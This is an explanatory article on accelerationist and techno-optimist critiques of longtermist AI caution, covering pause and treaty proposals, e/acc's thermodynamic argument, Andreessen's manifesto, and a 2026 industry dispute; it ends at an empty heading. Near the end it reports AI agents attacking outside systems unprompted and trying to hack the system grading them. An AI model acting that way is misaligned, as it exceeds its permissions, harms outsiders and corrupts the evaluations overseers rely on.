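# Accelerationist and techno-optimist critiques of longtermist caution

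## What longtermists ask to slow, and who objects

Governments, research funders and companies regularly have to judge proposals to slow a technology through a temporary pause, a limit on scale, a licence or a ban. They must weigh harms that may never happen against benefits that would be delayed or lost. Many of the people who make such proposals in artificial intelligence (AI) and parts of biology are longtermists. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) define longtermism roughly as the view that making the long-term future go better is among the most important moral tasks today. They have in mind thousands or even millions of years, whereas most calls for long-term planning concern decades. Critics of longtermist caution include technology investors, writers on economic growth, philosophers of science and virologists, who disagree with longtermists partly about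 facts and partly about values.

### Terms used in the dispute

Longtermism comes in a moderate and a strong form. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the strong form, the view that far-future effects matter most in our choices today. They define the far future as everything from about a century from now. Their main reason is the number of people who may yet live. Their most restricted estimate is 100 trillion future people, assuming ten billion people per century for a million years. Their main estimate is ten billion times larger because it includes some chance that humanity settles space or creates conscious digital minds.

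An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically reducing humanity's potential. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. A dictatorship that used AI police and soldiers to make itself permanent would also be one, even if billions of people lived under it.

Longtermists usually compare such risks by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives. As a benchmark, Greaves and MacAskill use the distribution of malaria bednets, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 1–10% that experts tend to give, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would remove one hundredth of that risk. This would lower the chance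 of catastrophe by one in 100,000, or one in a trillion per $100. With 100 trillion future people at stake, each $100 would save an expected 100 lives. On these figures, AI safety work does 4,000 times as much good as bednets.

The result depends heavily on the inputs, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports those inputs. If the risk is 0.001% and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, the same $100 saves 0.001 lives, and spending it on bednets saves 25 times as many. They consider that combination of figures unreasonable but grant that this is contentious.

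Discounting means reducing the value of later benefits by a fixed percentage a year, called the discount rate. At 1% a year, a life saved a century from now counts as 0.37 of a life saved today, and a life saved in a thousand years counts as about 1/21,000. A 1% rate shrinks the 100 trillion future people in the restricted estimate above to the equivalent of about ten billion, and the 100 lives per $100 to 0.01, which is less than bednets achieve. Economists discount money partly because later generations will probably be richer. The dispute is over discounting well-being merely because it comes later. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley reject this in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, arguing that an event's moral importance does not depend on its date. Most moral philosophers agree with them. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists, which Greaves and MacAskill cite,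 38% endorsed a rate of zero.

Views also differ on whether people who never come to exist lose anything. On a person-affecting view, only the effects on people who exist or will exist anyway matter. On an impersonal view, the loss of possible future lives matters too, whoever would have lived them. If a pollutant left everyone now alive healthy but sterile, the harm on the first view would be the grief and hardship of the last generations. The second view would also include the loss of everyone who would have come after them.

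The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, compares two programmes. One is certain to lift a billion people out of poverty, and the other has a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each programme is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the present population. Someone who also counts the future generations that the war would prevent will strongly prefer the second.

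Which of these views one holds can determine whether delay seems justified, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's papers on the timing of technology illustrate. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill argued that people who care mainly about the present generation may learn how much AI could do for them, judge the risk small by comparison, and become accelerationists. Some longtermist arguments do not depend on the impersonal view. For example, future people would exist whether or not an AI system or a dictator took permanent control of a large population, but the takeover could affect how well they lived.

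Under the precautionary principle, developers should hold back a technology that might do grave harm until they have shown it to be safe. A regulator applies the principle by keeping a new pesticide off the market until its maker has ruled out serious harm. Unlike expected-value reasoning, the principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, so it can block a technology whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Longtermists use both arguments, often in the same document, so readers may want to check which one a proposal relies on.

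### Requests for a slowdown

The first widely known request came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. They argued that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. In the *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it was not seeking a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

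Later proposals went further. By November 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had set out a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, enforced by capping computing power. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build such a system safely, and strong public support for building it. Unlike a six-month pause, it would have no fixed end date.

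The most detailed proposals come from the circle of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. On the book's website they published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps engineers count to measure a run's size. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance to a new international agency. Owners of more than 16 top-grade AI chips, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities; 16 such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agency could grant exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses it judged safe.

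Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, worked out a closely related scheme. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a halt, led jointly by the United States and China, that could last for decades. Its limit on training computation is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models available in 2025, each took four or five times as much as the agreement would allow, so nobody could legally train another model of that size without an exception. People could keep using existing systems, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says research could continue on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation.

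Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, give up the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It would also open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course. They say that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but they make an exception for superintelligence because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Their argument gives no reason to support a halt to readers who put the chance far lower, or who think developers will be able to correct their mistakes as they go. Much of the 2026 dispute over the pace of AI concerns these two points.

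In biology, longtermist caution has mostly meant support for limits on gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Longtermists worry that someone will release an engineered pathogen, by accident or on purpose. Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates of the chance of an extinction-level pandemic in the next hundred years that range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. A range that wide is a clearer case for preparation than for any particular restriction, and their own calculation concerns spending on health systems, not a research ban. For AI, too, they recommend safety research and cooperation between countries and companies, but do not ask for a halt. A strong longtermist can therefore oppose a given slowdown.

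### Caution without longtermism

Support for slowing AI extends well beyond longtermists. The Decoder reported that the signatories of the 2023 letter included the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. Supporters of the 2025 statement included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). These people probably do not share a theory about the value of future generations. Some supporters of a halt fear unemployment, surveillance or war more than extinction.

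Concern about extinction doesn't require longtermism either. Alexander observes that an AI catastrophe within a few decades would kill his readers and everyone they know. By his arithmetic, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it is worth about 7,000 present lives, which would cost some $30 million to save through the most effective charities. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* similarly argues that governments should spend much more on reducing such risks, given the value they already place on a life. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, agrees that work on these risks matters even without longtermism. Refuting longtermism would therefore not be enough to refute a proposal to slow AI, because even without the much larger number of future lives, the calculation would still include the deaths of eight billion living people.

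Many longtermists also want advanced technology eventually. Greaves and MacAskill's largest population estimates depend on spaceflight and digital minds, which a technologically stagnant world would never produce. According to Transformer's *Book Review* of his and Soares's book, Yudkowsky began his career trying to build a superhuman AI because he was drawn to the progress it could bring. When the Future of Life Institute announced the 2025 statement, it said AI tools could help people flourish and solve pressing problems. For these longtermists, the dispute is about timing and conditions, and a slowdown that led to permanent abandonment would be a serious loss by their own standards.

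### The objections and the people who make them

Critics raise four main objections to longtermist caution:

- Caution forgoes benefits, because people who would have been cured, fed or made richer by a technology go without while it waits.
- Caution entrenches incumbents, because large firms can afford to comply with rules that keep smaller competitors out.
- Caution can raise total risk, because a delay may prolong other dangers or hand the lead to less careful developers.
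- Caution relies on forecasts that nobody can make, because the effects of a new technology depend on discoveries and decisions still to come.

Advocates of caution have themselves made points that support some of these objections. On the third objection, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, so they insist on a worldwide agreement. On the fourth, Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have overlooked the value of science and might have tried to help the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. They reply that a decision can be reasonable given what people know at the time, even if later knowledge shows it to be wrong. This answers a charge of irrationality, but it doesn't assure decision-makers today that their forecasts are reliable.

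Six groups make most of these objections.

| Objectors | Who they are | Main complaint about caution |
|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationists (e/acc) | A movement that began online in 2022 and wants technological progress, above all in AI, to go as fast as possible | Central control stops civilisation from adapting and growing |
| Techno-optimists | Investors, writers and others who think that technology solves more problems than it creates | Delay costs lives and prosperity |
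| Progress studies | Researchers and writers who study what causes scientific and economic progress and how to get more of it | Cautious people undervalue what growth does for health and safety |
| The abundance movement | Writers and policy groups who blame scarcity of housing, energy and science on rules that block building | Rules accumulate and outlast their reasons |
| Popperians | Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge | Probabilities of distant catastrophe have no sound basis |
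| Working life scientists | Virologists and others who do experiments on pathogens | Broad limits stop research that helps against disease |

The first two groups overlap in membership and rhetoric, but they value different things. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), the founders of e/acc say that they want intelligence to spread through the universe and that they have no particular loyalty to biological life. They think on a timescale at least as long as longtermists do, but disagree with them about what the future should contain and whether anyone can steer towards it. Opposition to longtermists was also part of how the movement formed. One founder, who uses the name Beff, recalled in a public conversation, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), that the group had bonded while mocking AI safety and effective altruists (members of a charitable movement in which many longtermists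 are active).

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, appeals more directly to people alive now. Fortune (2023) quotes his claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reproduces his list of ideas he considers hostile, including "existential risk" and the "Precautionary Principle". Other techno-optimists are less combative. James Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, interprets the manifesto's main point as being that technology and economic growth can improve people's lives, which few longtermists would deny.

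The remaining groups have narrower objections. Progress studies overlaps with longtermism, and Alexander suggests that longtermists might be unusually willing to pay for a tiny increase in the growth rate, since it would compound over centuries. Abundance writers generally want a government that builds more and obstructs less, so they may accept a safety rule if it is quick and clear. Popperians object to a method of reasoning, and would object equally if an accelerationist used it to promise utopia. Life scientists mostly work under biosafety rules already and argue over which experiments those rules should cover. A virologist who opposes a ban on altering influenza viruses may have no objection to a limit on AI training.

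## What effective accelerationism and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto argue

Two texts contain most of the accelerationist case. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Beff Jezos, and a co-author known as Bayeslord wrote *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022. Their argument starts from thermodynamics, the physics of energy and heat. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, relies on economics and history instead. A reader can reject the physics and still find the economic arguments persuasive, so the texts need to be considered separately.

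### Where the movement came from

In May 2022 the Twitter account Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, whose name mocks effective altruism. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Verdon, a Canadian who had worked on quantum computing at Google, ran the account. Verdon admitted that the announcement was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, but it caught the attention of prominent investors, including Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up funder Y Combinator.

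The founders' serious statements are more moderate than their slogans. Both have said repeatedly that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare, which Bayeslord calls "reliability engineering". They object to slowing technology out of fear. Their position is therefore compatible with wanting both faster AI and more safety research.

Before the movement existed, the British philosopher Nick Land used the word "accelerationism" for the view that capitalism is an autonomous process which reshapes society for its own ends. According to a summary in Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip*, Land thinks this leads to ever more advanced machines, with humans "extinct or irrelevant". Verdon and Bayeslord credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and they look forward to a "technocapital singularity", the end point of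 markets and machines improving each other. They are more hopeful than Land and expect conscious life to flourish and spread. Andreessen borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but insists that the machine works for people.

Some writers in the older accelerationist tradition see little of Land's thought in e/acc. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismisses it as ordinary free-market optimism under a new name. That description fits Andreessen better than it fits Verdon, who accepts that non-biological minds may succeed humans.

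### The thermodynamic argument

The founders' argument uses two terms from physics. Free energy is energy that can still do useful work, such as sunlight or fuel. Entropy measures how far energy has spread out and become useless for work, as when fuel burns and its heat drifts away. The argument has five steps:

1. Matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into heat.
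2. Life spreads because living things do this well, and intelligence helps them find more energy.
3. Companies, states and markets are larger organisms under the same pressure, so capitalism is also a form of intelligence.
4. The universe therefore favours futures in which civilisation captures ever more energy.
5. People should speed this process up, which the founders call following the "will of the universe".

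The founders cite the physicist Jeremy England for the first step. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014) starts from the established result that a process that releases heat is more likely than its reverse, and that the odds grow exponentially with the heat released. The heat is measured in units of kT, roughly the energy a molecule picks up from random jostling. A change that releases 10 units is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. A billiard ball rolling to rest releases around 10²⁰ units, so nobody will ever see heat from the cloth set it moving again.

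Perunov and colleagues then compare two outcomes that a system could reach from the same starting point:

ln(P₁/P₂) = ln(Ω₁/Ω₂) + ln(R₁/R₂) + (Ψ₁ − Ψ₂) − (Φ₁ − Φ₂)

P is the probability of reaching each outcome, and Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as that outcome. R is the probability of returning to the start when everything runs in reverse, which is higher when there are fewer barriers. Ψ is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies between runs.

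Suppose outcome 1 releases 20 units more heat than outcome 2 and the other terms are equal. Outcome 1 is then about 485 million times as likely, which is the exponential preference that Verdon and Bayeslord have in mind. If outcome 1 also lies behind higher barriers, so that R₁ is smaller than R₂ by a factor of e³⁰, the total falls from 20 to −10 and outcome 2 becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Under England's result, then, the outcome that releases more heat is more likely only when the other terms do not outweigh the heat, and nobody can calculate those terms for anything as complicated as a cell.

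Physicists also dispute how much the result explains. According to *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), England's idea, which he calls dissipative adaptation, is still somewhat controversial. A path that absorbs energy is more likely than its own reverse, but it may be less likely than a different path from the same start.

Even where the idea works, energy use need not rise. The heat in the equation is the heat released on the way to an outcome, not the rate at which the system uses energy afterward. Kachman, Owen and England (2017), in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, simulated 20 particles that randomly formed and broke spring-like bonds while a regular force pushed one of them back and forth. When stretched bonds were harder to break, networks that vibrated in time with the force lasted longer, and the system came to absorb more energy than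 randomly bonded particles would. When stretched bonds broke more easily, the vibrations broke those networks apart, and the remaining ones absorbed less energy than random networks. The same law covers both cases, so predicting that energy use will rise requires further facts about the system.

The second step applies the idea to life. The blog post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* tests it with the example of a tree. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil, so the tree has no obvious advantage in producing heat. The same problem arises with planets. Mercury has no life and is much smaller than Earth, but it is so much closer to the Sun that it receives and gives off roughly the same total energy. One commenter replied that a tree probably does release more heat than the soil would without it. Another suggested that the theory might work in small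 regions where light would otherwise pass straight through. If so, England's idea may help explain how life begins in particular chemical settings, but it falls far short of a law of history.

Verdon and Bayeslord support the third step with an analogy between organisms and institutions, but they don't derive it. Companies survive by making a profit, and a profitable company may use less energy than its rivals. LED lamps displaced incandescent bulbs because they gave the same light with much less electricity. Total energy use has still risen with economic growth, but for economic reasons that the equation doesn't help explain.

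The fourth step extends the argument to the whole universe, where England's assumptions fail. His result applies to a system that receives work from outside and sheds heat into surroundings at a fixed temperature, but as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe does work on it. Entropy would also be a strange measure of success on that scale, because black holes account for nearly all the entropy of the universe's contents. Two merging black holes of a few solar masses create more entropy than a civilisation running on all the starlight of the Milky Way would create in many billions of years, so throwing matter into black holes would maximise entropy better than building cities. The founders could answer that they care about intelligent civilisation, not entropy as such, and the *Notes* do mention converting energy into "utility". But then their goal comes from their own values,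 and the physics does not support it over any other.

The last step of the argument infers what ought to happen from what usually happens. A reader who commented on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient on the grounds that the universe wants her body to feed other organisms. Nobody would accept that reasoning. Moreover, if the trend towards growth is unavoidable, regulators cannot stop it and no movement is needed to advance it. If people can resist the trend, the fact that growth usually happens does not give them a reason to let it continue.

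Some defenders of e/acc reply that selection shapes values too, so the values that last will be those that help their holders grow. They may be correct about which values will become common, but spreading widely doesn't show that a value is right, just as a cult wouldn't prove its doctrine by having more children than everyone else.

These objections don't refute the more modest claim that groups that command more energy and intelligence tend to outcompete those with less. This tendency is a practical problem for any country that plans to slow down alone, but it isn't a reason to welcome the result.

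### Arguments that do not need the physics

Four other arguments appear in one or both texts. They would stand even if England had never written on the subject.

#### Markets correct errors faster than planners

Andreessen takes this argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge of what people need and how to make it is spread among millions of buyers and sellers. Prices carry that knowledge through the economy, while a central office can collect only a fraction of it. A company that misjudges its customers loses them and must change or close, but a regulator may not find out for years that it was wrong about a technology.

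Verdon and Bayeslord also draw on Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology. In simplified form, it holds that a population improves faster when there is more variation within it. Suppose half of a set of competing methods grow by a factor of 1.0 a year and half by 1.2. The average is 1.1, and after a year it rises by about 0.009 because the better methods now make up a larger share. If the factors are 0.8 and 1.4, the average is still 1.1 at first but rises by about 0.082, nine times as much. On this argument, a rule that pushes all developers towards the same approach slows learning because it reduces variation.

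Longtermists can accept all this for ordinary products. But competition improves things by letting some attempts fail, which works only if someone survives to learn from the failure. If a company's new product had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be eight million lives. The company could lose no more than its own value, and no customers would remain to punish it, so the product's price would not reflect the danger.

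Much then depends on whether a fatal AI failure would follow smaller, visible ones. A comment on the blog post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* says the main difference between the camps is that accelerationists believe markets alone will make AI behave as people want. Customers have good reason to reject unreliable systems, but they cannot respond to a fault that stays hidden until the system is powerful enough to do great harm.

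Hayek's argument is also stronger against some rules than others. An agency would need vast knowledge to decide which AI products society needs, and much less to cap the size of training runs, though it would still have to estimate the size at which they become dangerous.

#### Technology has a good record

Andreessen lists problems that people once thought permanent and the inventions that relieved them: the Green Revolution for hunger, vaccines for epidemics, and electric light for darkness. He argues that growth can come only from population, natural resources or technology, and that lasting growth has to come from technology because populations are starting to shrink and resources are limited. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. By that estimate, a delay that costs developers $1 billion would cost everyone else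 about $49 billion.

He also blames the precautionary principle for the failure to build nuclear power plants on a large scale. He says opponents invented the principle to block the plants, which is doubtful, since historians usually trace it to West German environmental law of the 1970s. The example still matters, because countries that held back from nuclear power often burned coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity.

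The record is good evidence about typical technologies but weak evidence about rare disasters. If people had introduced 1,000 major technologies and none had caused extinction, a standard statistical rule would still put the risk from the next one at up to about 0.3%, or an expected 24 million deaths among eight billion people. Even this gives the record too much weight, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction. Nordhaus's estimate has a similar gap, since it covers the benefits that developers don't capture but not the harms they don't pay for.

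Nuclear fission, Andreessen's favourite example, also made nuclear weapons possible, and a large enough nuclear war would wipe out the gains from cheap electricity and much else. Technological superiority has also helped some societies colonise and enslave others, and it has given humans nearly complete power over other animals. Those cases might be more relevant than the history of vaccines to people facing an AI more capable than themselves.

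Despite this, the presumption in favour of new technology remains. Anyone who proposes slowing a technology should explain why it differs from the many that turned out well.

#### Central control is the greater danger

An authority able to stop AI development worldwide would have to monitor computing everywhere. Verdon and Bayeslord argue that a hierarchy fails badly when the people at the top are corrupt, and that information becomes less accurate as it passes up to them. A single world authority would also have no competing institutions to expose and replace it if it went bad. Andreessen also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies come to control their regulator.

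Longtermists have particular reason to take this seriously, because their definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent dictatorship. They reply that acceleration can also concentrate power, if one company or government gets far ahead of the rest. They also distinguish inspecting large data centres from general surveillance. Governments have inspected one another's nuclear facilities for decades without creating a world state.

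The two dangers can be compared directly. In an invented example, a treaty that cuts the chance of extinction from 5% to 3% and raises the chance of lasting tyranny from 1% to 2% reduces the total risk by one percentage point. If it raised the chance of tyranny to 4% instead, the total risk would increase by one point. Nobody has good estimates of the real figures. A proposal that gives only the reduction in extinction risk omits any increase in the risk of tyranny, which could outweigh that reduction.

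Critics also accuse the accelerationists themselves of authoritarianism. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* objects to the slogan "accelerate or die" because it presents one path as inevitable and dismisses anyone who questions it. The criticism applies to the slogan and to the "will of the universe", but hardly to the argument about corrupt hierarchies, which is a familiar case for dividing power.

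#### Withholding life-saving AI is a kind of killing

Andreessen writes that deaths are "a form of murder" if an AI that was prevented from existing could have averted them. Murder normally requires an intention to kill, which people who want a pause don't have, so the argument is stronger without the word. A regulator who delays an effective drug shares responsibility for the patients who die waiting, even if nobody can name them. If advanced AI would cure diseases, people who delay it share responsibility for the deaths it would have prevented.

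Philosophers who think killing is much worse than letting die can resist this conclusion. Longtermists who compare options by expected value mostly can't, since they count a foreseeable death the same whether someone causes it or allows it. Their best answer is that if people who delay a beneficial AI are responsible for the deaths that follow, so are people who rush out a dangerous one. Fortune, responding to the manifesto, asked about the lives that AI could end. The question is then which course would lead to more deaths.

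Fortune also doubted that anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. That was a fair reply in 2023, but it is weaker now because the treaty drafts of 2025, despite their medical exemptions, would limit the general-purpose models that researchers also use. The exemptions will protect less medical research if future cures come from those models rather than from narrow systems.

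### A vast future, but for whom

Accelerationists and longtermists both hope for a civilisation much larger than today's. Andreessen thinks Earth could easily support 50 billion people and expects humanity to settle other planets. He wants to raise everyone to the American level of energy use and then multiply it by 1,000. For eight billion people that comes to about 72,000 terawatts, or roughly 60% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. If nuclear reactors on the ground supplied it, their waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 30°C, so most of this growth would have to happen in space. Verdon and Bayeslord also conclude that growth leads into space, but their reason is that most free energy lies beyond the solar system.

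The camps differ over who should live in that future. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist, and he and Bayeslord compare attachment to the human form to the belief that the Sun orbits the Earth. Andreessen, by contrast, believes that people are and will remain the masters of technology.

Not all longtermists insist on human bodies either. They mostly care whether future minds have good lives and worthwhile aims, and they doubt that competition will ensure this. The *Notes* briefly argue that unconscious "zombie" intelligences are no cause for worry because conscious ones would outcompete them. The founders give no evidence for this, and a system could plausibly be good at gathering resources without feeling anything. According to one commenter, Verdon also doubts that AI would kill everyone, on the grounds that a world with less consciousness would have less value, but an outcome is not unlikely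 just because it would be bad.

If AI systems displaced humanity and filled the galaxy with happy, conscious machines, the outcome would be a success by the standard of the *Notes* and a failure by Andreessen's. Some longtermists would see great value in the machines' lives, while others would regard the loss of humanity and its values as a catastrophe. If the machines felt nothing, the outcome would be a failure on all three views. Longtermists would spend money and accept delay to make a future of unfeeling machines less likely, while the founders of e/acc trust selection to prevent it.

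### The founders in 2025 and 2026

Verdon has turned much of his attention to hardware. Extropic, the company he co-founded in 2022, designs chips that compute with probabilistic bits, which fluctuate between 0 and 1, and he was still developing them in 2025. His politics have become more partisan. In 2023 he described the contest between left and right as over, and e/acc followers split about evenly between the two in an informal poll. In November 2026 he wrote that the Democratic Party was allying with "Islamo-Communists" to destroy the United States.

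Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reissued an October 2023 podcast episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, in which he and Horowitz, his business partner, answer listeners' questions about the essay. Andreessen and Verdon both stand to profit from rapid growth in AI, Andreessen as an investor and Verdon as a chip designer.

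## What "decel" means and where the camps stand in 2026

"Decel" is short for "decelerationist", a derogatory name for someone who wants to slow a technology. By late 2023, accelerationists were using it for people who urged caution about AI. According to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the word is presumably a play on "incel", a member of an online subculture of men embittered by having no sexual partners. If so, anyone who uses it is suggesting that cautious people are resentful and weak, whatever their reasons for caution.

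"Doomer" is older than "decel." In the 2000s, internet users applied it to people who expected dwindling oil supplies to bring down industrial society. In the AI debate, it means someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Accelerationists often use the two words together, but "doomer" describes a belief about the future and "decel" a policy preference. A trade unionist who wants to slow AI to protect jobs may not expect a catastrophe. John Strand, a security consultant quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, compares AI to the atomic arms race but doubts that a slowdown would hold unless both the United States and China took part.

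"Doomer" had entered political reporting by September 2026. It appears in the headline of Scribner (2026), *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, and as a category in eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the dispute by the news agency AFP. The argument behind "decel" reached politics easily because some of the investors who took up accelerationism also have influence in Washington. They include, according to eNCA, Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI. Their circle calls its opponents a well-financed doomsday "cult". Andreessen and his allies fund political action committees that support candidates of both parties, and the AI company Anthropic leads an effort to match their spending.

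### How the labels distort an argument

Calling someone a decel changes the subject from one technology to technology in general. The reasoning usually runs as follows:

1. This person wants to slow the most advanced AI.
2. People who want that are hostile to technology.
3. Technology has made life much better.
4. This person is therefore wrong.

The third step is broadly true, but the second is often false. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a clear counterexample. He may be wrong about AI, but not because he has overlooked what technology does for people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks developers to slow down but also expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

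People who say "doomer" make a similar mistake when they treat a probability as a prediction. Many participants in the debate quote their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Someone whose p(doom) is 5% thinks such a catastrophe is unlikely, but may still want strong precautions because so many lives are at stake.

The word "decel" fits some people, including those who would object to almost any powerful new technology and those who keep adding conditions as developers meet the old ones. A reader can check whether it fits someone by asking which technologies that person wants to speed up, and what evidence would persuade them to let the disputed one go ahead.

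### The dispute of September 2026

During the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the system that graded their work. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

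In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also feared a repeat of the OpenAI incident with more capable agents. He thought that within six to twelve months, a swarm of such agents might take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

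Amodei's plan has three parts. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls this "pacing" and says it does not mean halting training or technical progress.

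He also thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. An accelerationist could answer that researchers will learn even more from next year's models, so the best time to slow down will always seem to be in the future. Amodei's argument therefore depends on dangerous capabilities being close. He offers no calculation for his estimate of six to twelve months, which assumes that capabilities will grow faster than developers can correct the behaviour seen in the summer.

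Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all supported the call, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). Technology shares fell the next trading day, with the chipmaker Nvidia down 3.4%. The three best-known opponents gave different reasons.

**Donald Trump** rejected both the danger and the remedy. On 14 September he phoned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. As Scribner reports, Trump told him that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He suggested that political opponents or China might be behind the resistance to AI, but offered no evidence of a hoax. He also told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The warning about China would matter even if the danger were real, and Amodei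 shares part of it. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Beijing dismissed the American statements as "fearmongering".

**Jensen Huang** was more moderate. He said that predictions of the end of the world were "not grounded in science", but he praised Coxon's courage and said that a company should pause if it felt out of control. Otherwise, he said, companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Huang thinks companies can move both fast and safely without new laws. His rule relies on a company noticing in time that something is wrong and being willing to stop while its rivals continue. Nvidia sells the chips on which most advanced AI runs, so Huang has a large financial interest in whether AI companies slow down.

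Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the fullest case against a coordinated slowdown. He argued that people will not want agents that ignore their wishes, so companies that neglect safety will lose customers. They also face "significant liability" for harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He gave the example of Muse, an AI agent that Meta held back for several months to make it safer, without asking its competitors to do the same.

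The delay is good evidence that a company will sometimes put off a product voluntarily. It is weaker evidence about whether companies will slow the training of more powerful models, where a rival might gain a lasting lead. Customer demand also protects customers better than it protects others. The agents in the summer incident attacked outsiders, who had no subscription to cancel. Liability can cover outsiders, but compensation tends to come late. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims that it had misled the public about the harm its social media might do to children, who had been using it for years.

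### Three questions in place of two camps

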